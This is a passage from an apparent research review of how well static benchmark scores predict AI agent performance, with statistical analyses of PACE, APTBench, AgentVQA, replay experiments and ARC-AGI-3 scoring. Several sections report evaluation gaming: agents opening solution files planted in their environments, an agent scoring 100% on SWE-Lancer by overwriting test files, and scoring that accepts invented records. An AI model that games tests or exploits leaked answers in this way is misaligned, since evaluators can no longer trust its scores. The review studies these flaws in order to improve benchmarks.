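The last column comes from a second regression, which uses the same questions to predict which of two models has the higher agent score. Random guessing would get half the pairs right.

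This is better evidence than the 2024 study offers, because all 14 models are recent and fairly strong, and PACE still orders most of them correctly. It does so at less than 1% of the cost of running the agents. The individual figures are uncertain, though, and Song and colleagues give no error bars. With 14 models, a rank correlation of 0.67 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.9. Without the 300 redraws, the figure for SWE-bench Verified falls to 0.39. PACE ranks models slightly better on average with 25 questions (0.83) than with 100 (0.81), so differences of a few hundredths are probably noise.

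### One shared factor in 54 benchmarks

To find out how many different things a large set of benchmarks measures, Shi and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the scores of their 16 combinations of model and harness on 54 benchmarks. A single shared factor explains most of the variation, so a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. The harnesses add one more dimension of variation.

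They also selected benchmarks one at a time using their rank correlations. After 12 selections, each of the other 42 benchmarks correlated at 0.7 or higher with at least one of those selected. A benchmark's difficulty did not determine whether it was redundant. Scores on BigCodeBench, a hard programming test, could largely be predicted from scores on other benchmarks, but scores on FinanceAgent and the biology questions of LAB-Bench could not.

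Shi and colleagues conclude that the other 42 add little information. But if the scores follow a normal distribution, two benchmarks with a rank correlation of 0.7 still order about one in four pairs of systems differently.

The choice of systems also makes a correlation of 0.7 weaker evidence that two benchmarks are related. The 16 combinations contain only eight models, each in two harnesses, and the estimated differences between models span a range about five times as wide as the differences between harnesses. The data are therefore closer to eight independent systems than to sixteen. If a benchmark were unrelated to the 12 selected ones, and those were unrelated to each other, its chance of reaching a correlation of 0.7 with at least one of them, in either direction, would be about 3% with 16 independent systems and about 50% with eight.

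All 42 benchmarks reached the threshold, which is very unlikely to happen by chance, so the shared factor is real. But reaching the threshold is weak evidence that any particular benchmark is redundant. The eight models also come from three companies and include larger and smaller versions from each, such as Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. A large model outperforms a smaller one in the same family at nearly everything, so a set of models chosen this way will tend to show a strong common factor.

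Shi and colleagues also ran their static benchmarks through agent harnesses, with tools and files available. Their analysis shows that agents' scores correlate across many kinds of task, but it does not directly compare models' single-response answers with their performance as agents.

### Weak correlations and changed rankings

Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *APTBench*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about popular static benchmarks. They wanted to assess base models, which have learned from large amounts of text but have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Base models cannot usefully run as agents, so developers judge them by static scores. To test whether those scores predict how the finished models perform as agents, Qin and colleagues gathered published results for 12 models, including DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. They compared the base versions' static scores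 with the finished versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench (tasks in a terminal) and two parts of Tau2-Bench, in which the agent serves a simulated customer.

Most of the correlations between scores on fixed questions and performance on agent tasks were weak, and most were negative. Six models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU but differed by as much as 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, while DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 scored above 92, yet all three repaired software about equally well.

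Training between the two measurements also affects the comparison. Developers turn base models into agents in different ways, so a good base model with little agent training can perform worse than a weaker one with a lot. Because some published scores were missing, several correlations rest on fewer than 12 models. The result is a good reason not to choose a base model by its MMLU score, but it is weaker evidence on whether a finished model's static scores predict its performance as an agent.

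Qin and colleagues also found that other static questions predict agent performance much better. They turned records of successful work into 5,982 questions about software engineering and web research. One type of question shows the model a task and the first steps toward completing it, then asks for the best next step. Scores on these questions correlate strongly with scores on SWE-bench Verified, so questions with fixed answers can predict agent performance when they resemble decisions an agent has to make. Part of the correlation may arise because some of the software questions use bug reports from SWE-bench. This overlap cannot explain why scores on the web research questions also correlate strongly with SWE-bench Verified. General differences in strength between models are a more likely reason.

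Gupta, Konan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVQA*, studied models that take images as well as text. They assembled 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 23 datasets about web agents, robotics, games, spatial planning and video filmed from a person's own viewpoint. A typical question shows a phone screen and asks what to tap next. They tested 22 models and, for some of them, compared the ranking with the rankings on three general benchmarks:

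| Compared with AgentVQA | Questions used | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (college-level questions with images) | 250 | 0.67 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 150 | 0.59 |
| ChartQAPro (questions about charts) | 250 | 0.44 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, ranks second on AgentVQA and fifth on GPQA-Diamond. Gupta and colleagues take such differences in rank as evidence that ordinary benchmarks do not reliably predict how well a model performs as an agent. But AgentVQA also uses fixed questions, so the table compares only fixed-question benchmarks. Some of the differences may also be due to sampling error. On 150 questions, the standard error of a score of 90% is about 2.4 points, which is enough to change the order of models with similar scores.

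AgentVQA compares how models rank on its fixed questions with how they rank on SpatialWorld, an interactive test in which agents move and act in simulated surroundings. Across 12 models, the ranking on AgentVQA's spatial planning questions had a correlation of 0.895 with the ranking on SpatialWorld's physical tasks. The correlations were lower for AgentVQA's other subjects. Like APTBench, AgentVQA suggests that fixed questions predict an interactive test best when both involve the same kind of decision.

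### The effect of comparing only the best models

The results differ partly because the researchers compared different groups of models. Static scores can separate weak models from strong ones very well and still be poor predictors of how the strongest models rank, an effect statisticians call restriction of range.

Let $r$ be the ordinary correlation between static and agent scores across all models. Rescale both scores so that their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 1. The best straight line through the data then has slope $r$. It accounts for a share $r^2$ of the variance in agent scores, and the remaining $1 - r^2$ is scatter around the line. Now keep only the frontier models, the most capable ones of the day, and let $u$ be the standard deviation of their static scores as a share of the full one. If the line and the scatter stay the same, the variance that the line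 accounts for shrinks to $u^2r^2$, while the scatter remains $1 - r^2$. The correlation among frontier models is therefore

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{u^2r^2 + 1 - r^2}}$$

Take a correlation of 0.9 across all models and frontier models whose static scores have 30% of the full spread. This gives

$$r' = \frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{\sqrt{0.09 \times 0.81 + 0.19}} = \frac{0.27}{0.513} \approx 0.53$$

The next table shows other values of $u$. Its last column assumes normally distributed scores within each group.

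| Spread of static scores, as a share of the full spread | Correlation with agent scores | Pairs ordered the same way by both |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 86% |
| 50% | 0.72 | 76% |
| 30% | 0.53 | 68% |
| 10% | 0.20 | 56% |

The relation between the two abilities is the same in every row. Yet even if both calculate correctly, someone who studies all models will report that static scores are an excellent predictor of agent performance, while someone who studies only the best models will report that they are a poor one.

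Most of the models in Qin and colleagues' data score between 80 and 90 on MMLU and GSM8K, while scores on SWE-bench Verified run from about 20 to over 60. A narrow range of scores weakens a positive correlation but cannot by itself reverse it. If the true correlation were 0.53, a sample of ten models would show a negative correlation only about 6% of the time. The many negative correlations therefore probably have another cause, such as the differences in later training.

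PACE achieves good correlations among strong models because it selects questions on which they still differ, rather than using total scores. Strong models all answer most questions in an old benchmark correctly, so their total scores vary little, and selecting questions restores some of the lost spread. Ruan and colleagues did not need to do this because their models ranged from weak to strong.

### Abilities that no task requires

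A factor analysis can find only differences that appear in the scores it is given. Suppose that models differ greatly in how they respond to changes in the world, but no benchmark in the battery includes such a change. The scores, and therefore the factors, would be the same whether all the models responded well or all responded badly.

Earlier results about general factors come from test batteries with this gap. Ruan and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Burnell and colleagues of HELM, a broad collection of static tests, in which three factors account for 82% of the variation. The analysis shows how the abilities in HELM are related, but we cannot tell from HELM's scores whether a fourth factor would appear if tasks with unknown rules or an uncooperative partner were added.

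Shi and colleagues' battery is much wider but still has few tasks of the missing kinds, since it leaves out Tau3-Bench and at least some of its Gaia2 tasks were broken. Even if some of the 54 benchmarks test an unusual ability, that ability may barely affect the main factors. Principal component analysis ranks patterns by how much variation they explain, and an ability that matters in one benchmark out of 54 explains very little.

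The evidence from PACE has a similar gap, because none of its four targets includes a customer whose wishes the agent must discover or an environment that changes while the agent works. Three of the targets are about software, and the fourth is about finding answers. Song and colleagues warn that if an agent benchmark requires an ability that no static benchmark measures, PACE cannot recover the missing information.

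Their warning is probably too strong in one respect. Static scores could still predict an ability they don't measure if that ability rises and falls with general strength. For example, models that are better at code and mathematics may also be better at exploring an unfamiliar game. Researchers would have to test a range of models on exploration to find out, because a high correlation on SWE-bench doesn't show whether static scores predict exploration.

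### Predicting a ranking, a level, or the presence of an ability

The claim that static scores predict agent performance can mean that they predict which of two models is the better agent, what score a model will get on agent tasks, or whether a model has a certain ability. The studies support these claims to different degrees.

The evidence that scores on fixed questions predict performance on agent tasks is strongest for rankings. PACE orders about 84% of pairs of models correctly across its four benchmarks, and static questions about spatial planning rank models in much the same order as SpatialWorld does. This is accurate enough to pick promising models from a long list before running full agent tests, but not to choose between two close competitors, since PACE gets about one pair in five wrong on SWE-bench Verified.

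There is also some evidence that agent scores can be predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, PACE's average error was 2.1 points, but Lasso's was only 2.8, even though its predictions were barely useful for ranking the models, with a correlation of 0.15. When most models score within a few points of each other, any guess near their average will have a small error. On GAIA, PACE's error was 5.8 points, against 8.6 for Lasso.

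PACE's predictions also apply only to conditions like those used to fit them. All the agent scores used for fitting come from the OpenHands harness, and Song and colleagues leave open whether the method works with others. They expect larger errors for models with a new architecture or kind of training, and recommend refitting as models change. Developers who know the 100 questions could train on them and raise the predicted score without improving the agent.

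The studies do not show that a predicted score establishes an ability. SWE-bench Verified involves no images, but 63 of the 100 questions PACE selects to predict it come from VisualPuzzles and VisualWebBench, which test understanding of pictures and web pages. Song and colleagues explain that these questions best distinguish the leading models from one another. The questions help with prediction because models that do well on them also tend to repair software well, but a correct answer to a visual puzzle does not show that a model can fix a bug.

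All four agent benchmarks require models to recover from errors, but at most three of the 100 questions used to predict scores on each one come from static benchmarks that test this ability. A model could therefore receive a high predicted score without having shown that it can recover from a mistake.

A predicted benchmark score can be accurate even if the model fails every task of one kind. If five of an agent benchmark's 100 tasks require the agent to respond to an unexpected change, a model that solves 90% of both kinds of task scores 90%. A model that solves 90% of the ordinary tasks and none of those five scores 85.5%. The gap of 4.5 points is smaller than PACE's average error on GAIA or SWT-Bench, so a prediction of 90% for the second model would count as a success by the standards of these studies.

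## Agent tasks that a fixed routine can solve

An agent can pass some interactive tasks by following a fixed routine. In software repair, for example, a model may have learned in training to list the files, open the one that the bug report mentions, edit it, run the tests and submit. Each step depends on the one before, since the agent can't sensibly edit code it hasn't read, but the agent looks only for information it expects and never changes the order of the steps. SWE-bench Verified counts the task as solved if the final code passes the tests, whether or not the agent would have changed its plan after an unexpected discovery.

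The prompt itself may supply the routine. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) told agents on SWE-bench Verified to find the relevant code, write a script that reproduces the error, edit the source, rerun the script and consider unusual cases. They then tested how agents react when the environment contains something that agents following such a routine would not look for.

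### Solutions placed in the environment

Engländer and colleagues put the complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it. In Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, they put it in a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents manage email, notes and calendars by typing commands, they added a command whose description said it returns the complete solution to the task. They tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7, and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning with extra training on terminal tasks. Each model normally had ten attempts at every task.

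An attempt counts as a discovery if the output of any command shows the agent that the solution exists. It counts as an interaction if the agent then issues a command that refers to the solution, for instance to read or run it. The interaction measure is

$$\text{interaction@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts at a task and $c$ is the number of those with an interaction. The fraction is the probability that $k$ attempts drawn at random from the $n$ include no interaction. Subtracting it from 1 gives the probability of at least one, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages this over the tasks. Discovery@k uses the same formula, with $c$ counting discoveries. If an agent opens the solution in three of ten attempts, interaction@1 is 30%, while interaction@5 is $1 - 21/252$, or about 92%. The figures for $k = 1$ therefore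 describe an agent's usual behaviour better:

| Benchmark | Model | Discovery@1 | Interaction@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command A | 79.7% | 50.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Command A | 93.9% | 14.8% |
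| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld | Command A | 90.8% | 6.3% |

The first measure, Discovery@k, records only whether an agent receives an observation, which is less than the word "discovery" suggests. *RobotWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that control robots, separates this from looking at the observation and from changing an action because of it. On AppWorld, the prompt tells agents to list the available commands before they start, so nearly every agent receives the line about the solution, whether or not it pays attention.

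The paper concludes that agents ignore the solutions they discover in most attempts, even under the best settings. This is true of all three models on AppWorld and SWE-bench Verified, but on Terminal-Bench it is true only of gpt-oss-120b, which interacted with 46% of the solutions it discovered. Dividing interactions by discoveries gives about 63% for both GLM-4.7 and Command A on that benchmark.

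The solutions raised scores only slightly where agents rarely used them. The pass rate of gpt-oss-120b rose from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, but only from 40.5% to 43.1% on AppWorld and from 45.9% to 46.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Only the separate interaction measure shows that, on the last two benchmarks, the agent left a complete solution unused in most of its attempts.

### Reasoning effort, tools and training

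With more reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b more often used the solutions it found on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. At low, medium and high effort, it interacted with the solution in 11%, 28% and 37% of attempts on Terminal-Bench, and in 0.8%, 5.3% and 17.4% on SWE-bench Verified. On AppWorld, the rate stayed near zero at every level.

Many programming harnesses give the model an editor for replacing text in a file, in addition to the terminal. On SWE-bench Verified with solutions, adding an editor to the Terminus harness raised gpt-oss-120b's pass rate from 46.9% to 50.9% and lowered its interaction rate from 17.4% to 11.3%. In another harness, SWE-agent, the pass rate rose from 12.0% to 48.6% while interaction fell from 16.0% to 8.4%. Engländer and colleagues suspect that a model with an editor goes straight to editing, as it learned to do, and looks around less. A model that can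 make the repair itself also has less need for a ready answer. Either way, the final score rose while the agent made less use of an unexpected observation, so the score can't measure that use.

Training on tasks like those in the test had a less clear effect. One version of Command A was trained on AppWorld's own practice tasks and another on a broader set of terminal tasks. On AppWorld with solutions, the narrowly trained version passed more often on a single attempt (44.2% against 34.5%) but was less likely to interact with the solution at least once in ten attempts (26.9% against 41.5%). This may be partly because the researchers generated five attempts at each practice task and kept only the shortest successful one, which tends to exclude attempts with detours. On SWE-bench Verified, however, a version trained on software repair interacted with the solution more often than the version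 trained on terminal tasks (21.5% against 14.8%).

### Whether the agents overlooked the solutions or declined them

A well-behaved agent might avoid using a solution because doing so looks like cheating. All three prompts tell the agent to complete the task by itself, which it could take as a reason not to copy an answer. A low interaction rate would then reflect restraint rather than inattention.

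Engländer and colleagues tested a related explanation, that agents suspected a trap. They took the attempts in which the agent left the solution alone and had GLM-4.7 sort them into five categories, based on the agent's written reasoning in the three turns after the discovery. It found no case of suspicion on any benchmark, and at most 4.9% in which the agent said it preferred its own approach. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent never mentioned the solution in over 96% of these attempts. On Terminal-Bench, however, gpt-oss-120b mentioned it in about half of them and usually carried on without further comment. None of the categories was for an agent that considers using the answer improper. A model trained not to exploit leaked answers might also pass over one without writing down why, so the classification doesn't settle why agents left the solutions alone.

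Changing the file's name gives better evidence. If the word "solution" had deterred agents, they should have opened the file more often when it was called README.md, a name that programmers know well and that doesn't suggest an answer key. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b opened README.md in 37.5% of attempts and solution.sh in 37.1%. The Terminal-Bench prompt also told the agent to investigate every file it discovered, so leaving the file unopened meant disobeying an instruction. Inattention is the more likely explanation on this benchmark. Restraint is harder to rule out on AppWorld, where the solution was always labelled as such.

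When the researchers interrupted gpt-oss-120b as it discovered the solution file and asked whether anything it had observed might be relevant, its interaction rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 37% to 53%. When they told it at the start to find and run the file, the interaction rate reached 95% and the pass rate 81.7%, so the model was clearly able to use the file. But that instruction both draws attention to the file and permits its use, and either effect could explain the increase.

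Following up a discovery can also hurt performance. In a harder variant on Terminal-Bench, the researchers encrypted the solution and left instructions for decrypting it. gpt-oss-120b passed 37.9% of the time, compared with 44.5% when no solution was present, perhaps because some attempts wasted effort on decryption that an agent following a fixed routine would have skipped.

The models were also much weaker than the best of late 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and nobody appears to have published a replication with models that strong. The rise with reasoning effort suggests that stronger models might notice more, but stronger training against cheating could lower their interaction rates. A related result, from *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), also comes mostly from smaller models. The benchmark removes the cues to what each tool does, so agents have to find out by trying. Most models, including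 GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, did not complete any series of five tasks. This is consistent with a reliance on familiar patterns, though a series also counts as failed when the agent solves four of its five tasks.

### Withholding or scrambling observations

Placing solutions in an environment tests how an agent responds to a surprise. An experimenter can test whether ordinary feedback matters by removing it. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt, harness and permitted actions the same and changed only what the agent's tools returned. The agent received true results in one condition, no evidence in another and misleading evidence in a third. HotpotQA asks questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages and scores each answer by its overlap with the correct one. FEVER asks whether claims are true.

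| Task and model | True results | No evidence | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| GSM8K with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

GPT-4o kept 80% of its HotpotQA score when its searches returned no evidence. It presumably knew many of the answers already, so most of its score is not evidence that it can search. Newer models know more, so they can probably answer a larger share of the questions without searching.

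The gap between the first two columns shows how much the evidence helped, but it doesn't show how much adapting helped, since an agent that always sends the same searches would lose its evidence too. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) uses a stricter control, in which the model sees the scene once and must commit to a single action, to measure how much of a task needs no interaction.

A large drop under misleading results shows that the agent's answer depends on what it reads, but this dependence can be a weakness. An agent that copies whatever comes back would drop the most, while a more careful one would reject results that don't fit the question and use its own knowledge. GPT-4o scored 50 points lower with misleading results than with none, so it relied on them too much. When only the early results were misleading and later searches could return true ones, Qwen2.5-7B recovered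 to 39.1 on HotpotQA. Tests that deliberately introduce tool faults use the same kind of intervention to study recovery.

Removing feedback can change an agent's behaviour without changing its final score. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) describes a small test that hid an error message the agent had already seen. The agent ran another command and met the same error in all nine cases with the message hidden, but in none of the nine with it visible. An agent that loses a step this way still passes if it then repairs the program.

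Single comparisons of this kind can also mislead. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), GPT-6 Astra made two series of 20 attempts at each of eight physical tasks, keeping notes between attempts. In one series it received the official result after each attempt ended, and in the other it did not. Knowing the results raised the success rate on four tasks (for example, from 25% to 65% on installing a gear) but lowered it on three (for example, from 60% to 30% on tightening a nut). Each task had only one series per condition, and a bad early note can affect all the later attempts, so much of the difference may be due to chance.

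### Replaying recorded actions

D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) ran a more drastic check in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They recorded successful attempts by leading models at tasks on a computer or phone, then used a script to repeat the same clicks, taps and keystrokes without using any information from the screen.

| Benchmark | Source model | Source model's success | Replay's success |
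|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (96 of 201 tasks) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The script can beat the model it copies because it keeps a success and discards the failures. Suppose a model solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each independent attempt, and the experimenter records $k$ attempts. The script has something to replay if at least one attempt succeeded. If the task always starts in the same state and responds in the same way, the replay then succeeds too, so its chance of success is

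$$1 - (1 - p_i)^k$$

If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt, the chance that at least one of five recorded attempts succeeds is 83%. The average of this chance over all tasks, for $k$ attempts, is the usual measure called pass@k. With enough attempts, a script that replays the successful recordings can therefore come close to a perfect score on any such benchmark if the model sometimes solves each task.

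Adapting on such a task has zero value in the strict sense, but someone has to find the right actions first, as with Harbor's reference scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 was looking at the screen when it produced the actions that the script later copied. D'Oro and colleagues conclude that static environments largely measure whether the agent knows the correct sequence, which is a stronger claim than their experiment supports. The replay shows that the score can't distinguish an agent that relies on the screen from one that relies on memory, but it doesn't show which Claude relied on.

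There are other reasons to suspect that models use learned routines on OSWorld. The research organisation Epoch AI notes in *OSWorld*, its review of the benchmark, that most tasks require fewer than ten steps and take a person only a few minutes. XLANG, the group behind OSWorld, attributes the success of leading models on a revised version mainly to training on extensive records of people carrying out tasks. A model trained on such records may have learned the usual way to duplicate a slide or change a setting, even if it has not memorised any particular solution.

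DigiWorld, which D'Oro and colleagues built themselves, makes replay fail by varying the details of the task, the data in each app, the visual design and the starting screen. The script still managed simple tasks such as logging out, where the button is always in the same place. Its failure on other tasks shows that an agent must read the screen to find the right button, but not that it must ever change its strategy. A routine such as "open the search box, type the name, tap the matching result" would still work under all these variations.

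### Agents that do nothing and scripts without a model

The simplest check is to test an agent that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues did this while developing the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of guidelines for building and assessing agent benchmarks. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of Tau2-Bench, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some customers in these tasks make requests that the rules forbid, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. The correct result is then an unchanged database, which an agent that does nothing also produces. The empty-response agent passed 6% of the retail tasks.

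The share of tasks that an agent can pass without acting doesn't show how the real agents passed them. A good agent may look up the rules, explain them to the customer and correctly refuse the request. It gets the same score as an agent that does nothing, because both leave the database in the same state.

The checklist covers whether only an agent with the intended ability can solve the task, whether a positive result means success, and whether the developers properly report their results and the benchmark's weaknesses. Among other things, developers should keep the correct answers out of the agent's reach and make the expected final state complicated enough that trivial changes won't produce it. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had problems with the first point, seven with the second and all ten with the third. On SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% by overwriting the test files. Applying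 the checklist to CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, reduced an overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

These items catch many ways of passing without the intended ability, but none of the items on tasks and results requires a run with observations removed or actions fixed. One even calls for freezing the environment at release. This makes results reproducible, but if every task also has a single starting state, an agent could pass by replaying a fixed sequence of actions. DigiWorld avoids this problem and keeps results reproducible by resetting exactly to any one of many prepared states.

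A random agent is a slightly stricter check on a benchmark than an idle one. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through behavioural experiments, ran a script that presses a random valid key on every trial. The script passed some of the tests for characteristic behaviour too easily, so the developers tightened two of these tests, dropped one and replaced another. *BIABench* (2026), which covers the analysis of biological images, checks both ends of its scale. A submission with no analysis gets an outcome score of zero on every task, and the correct answers score about 1 wherever an answer file exists. A fixed analysis script might still score well, though.

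*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes a fixed script that nearly matched language models on ComtradeBench, where agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 points, and the script, a set of hand-written rules with no language model, got 96.8. The harness retried failed requests, fetched every page and removed duplicates, so the models had almost nothing to decide. The scoring program checked only the submission's form and its description of itself, so invented records scored as high as correct ones.

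Correcting only the scoring left the models tied, because the harness still made the decisions. Letting the models make the decisions under the original scoring hid their mistakes. With both changes, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. The rules responded to feedback by retrying failed requests. Their high score shows that the original benchmark required no decisions from a language model, although the environment still required responses to errors, which a programmer could write in advance.

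## Tests of exploration and learning from experience

Nobody can write a fixed script, like the one for ComtradeBench, for a task whose rules or goal are still unknown. The agent has to use some of its actions to find out how the task works, and a test has to measure both what the agent learns and how many actions it needs to learn it.

### The bandit problem

The standard model of this trade-off is the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. An agent faces several machines with unknown payoffs and has a fixed number of plays. It can exploit, by playing the machine that has paid best so far, or explore, by playing one it knows less about. Exploring may lower the payoff on the current play, but what the agent learns can improve every later play.

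Regret measures how much less the agent earns, on average, than someone who knew the best machine and always played it:

$$R_T = T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

Here $T$ is the number of plays, $\mu^*$ is the average payoff of the best machine, and $r_t$ is what the agent earns on play $t$.

Suppose there are two machines and 100 plays. One machine pays a coin with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Someone who knew would earn 60 coins on average. The agent tries each machine $n$ times, then spends its remaining plays on the one that paid more, choosing at random after a tie. Each play on the worse machine costs 0.2 coins on average, so the regret is

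$$R = 0.2n + 0.2\,(100 - 2n)(1 - q_n)$$

where $q_n$ is the probability that the agent ends up choosing the better machine.

| Trials of each machine | Chance of choosing the better one | Regret, in coins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.0 |
| 1 | 60% | 8.0 |
| 5 | 73% | 5.8 |
| 13 | 85% | 4.9 |
| 25 | 92% | 5.8 |
| 50 | no plays left | 10.0 |

Trying each machine thirteen times before choosing one gives the lowest regret. This strategy earns an average of 55.1 coins. A plan fixed in advance earns an average of 50 because it can't favour the better machine, so adapting adds at least 5.1 coins. An agent that reconsiders after every play can do better.

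An agent that stops exploring too early, after five trials, loses as much as one that stops too late, after 25. Regret measures only how much an agent lost, so we have to look at its plays to see why.

### What an agent encounters in ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small computer games in which the agent, unlike in a bandit problem, isn't told its goal or how to play. On each turn the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, or a short series of grids if something moves, and replies with one action. The possible actions are five keys, an undo command and a click on a chosen cell, and each game allows some of them. Nothing changes until the agent acts, so the games don't test how it responds to a world that changes by itself.

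The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers assume only that the player understands basic ideas such as objects, shapes, gravity and things that pursue goals. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

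The foundation used several checks to make sure that winning requires discovery. To test whether two games were different enough, the designers checked whether one program could solve both in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. This test catches only close copies. If each separate solution has 200 lines, the games count as too similar only when the joint program has 200 lines or fewer, so two games can share much of their logic and still pass.

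The designers also ran random players for up to a million steps and required every level after the first to remain unsolved. They generally required that random play solve a level at most once in 10,000 tries, but allowed a higher rate on introductory levels. Random play solves the first level of one public game, ls20, once in 355 tries.

The foundation released a program that scores 100% on the 25 public games by replaying human moves. As with the recordings on OSWorld, an agent that already has the winning moves does not need to adapt. The other 110 games are private, and hardly any fixed sequence of moves would win a game the agent has never seen, so scores on them depend almost entirely on adapting.

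Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them solved completely at first sight. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the environments therefore means that at least two of the ten testers solved each game, though a typical person may fail many of them.

### How the score works

The action efficiency score counts every action from the agent's first contact with a game, so it penalizes exploration as well as the actions that carry out a solution, much as regret does. But it compares the agent with people who were also new to the game, while regret compares it with someone who already knows the best choice. Action efficiency does not include the time the agent spends thinking between moves.

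If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the agent needs $a$, the agent's score on that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle values if their number is even. With a baseline of 10 actions, the formula gives these scores:

| Agent's actions | Level score |
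|---|---|
| 8 | 132% |
| 10 | 100% |
| 12 | 69% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 1% |

The text of *ARC-AGI-3* gives a maximum level score of 115%, but the formula squares 1.15, so the maximum is about 132%. The result in the last row of the table can't occur on the official leaderboard. The foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human median on a level, so a completed level earns at least about 4%.

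Later levels count for more. Level $l$ has weight $l$, and an agent that completes the first $k$ of a game's $n$ levels receives

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

where unfinished levels have $S_l = 0$. The first fraction is a cap, which stops very fast play on early levels from making up for unfinished later ones. The final score is the average over all games.

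For example, suppose an agent finishes three of a game's five levels, the first as efficiently as people and the next two with twice as many actions. The level scores are 100%, 25% and 25%, and the game score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.75)/15, or 15%. The agent has completed 60% of the levels, but the weights reduce this to 40%, and its slow play reduces it further. (The foundation's own examples have five levels, although its design rules call for at least six.)

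### Results from March to September 2026

The foundation changed the scoring soon after ARC-AGI-3's release. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the baseline was originally the second-best of ten players and that no level could score above 100%. Under those rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. Under the revised rules, Opus 4.6 leads the same group with 0.50%.

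The squared penalty for slowness lowers low scores further, but the limit on actions caps the effect. A model can't complete a level using much more than five times the human number of actions, so scores could be at most about five times as high without the squaring, and about 25 times as high with no penalty. Opus 4.6's score of 0.50% would rise to at most about 2.5% or 12.5%, respectively. Even if the score had counted only completed levels, with the same weights, it would still have been clear that the best model in March left most of the games unfinished.

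Scores then rose quickly. The next three figures in this table come from *OpenAI GPT-5.6* by the writer Alberto, the Opus 5 figure from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the last from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Score under the foundation's minimal setup |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at the March release) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
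| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% |

A score of 30% could describe an agent that finishes every level with 1.8 times as many actions as people, or one that plays as efficiently as people but finishes few levels. The second seems closer to the truth. ARC Prize reports that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 solved five previously unsolved environments, four of them at or above the human level. Most of the differences in the table probably reflect how many games the models worked out, and the squared penalty matters less than the formula suggests.

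### The dispute over the harness

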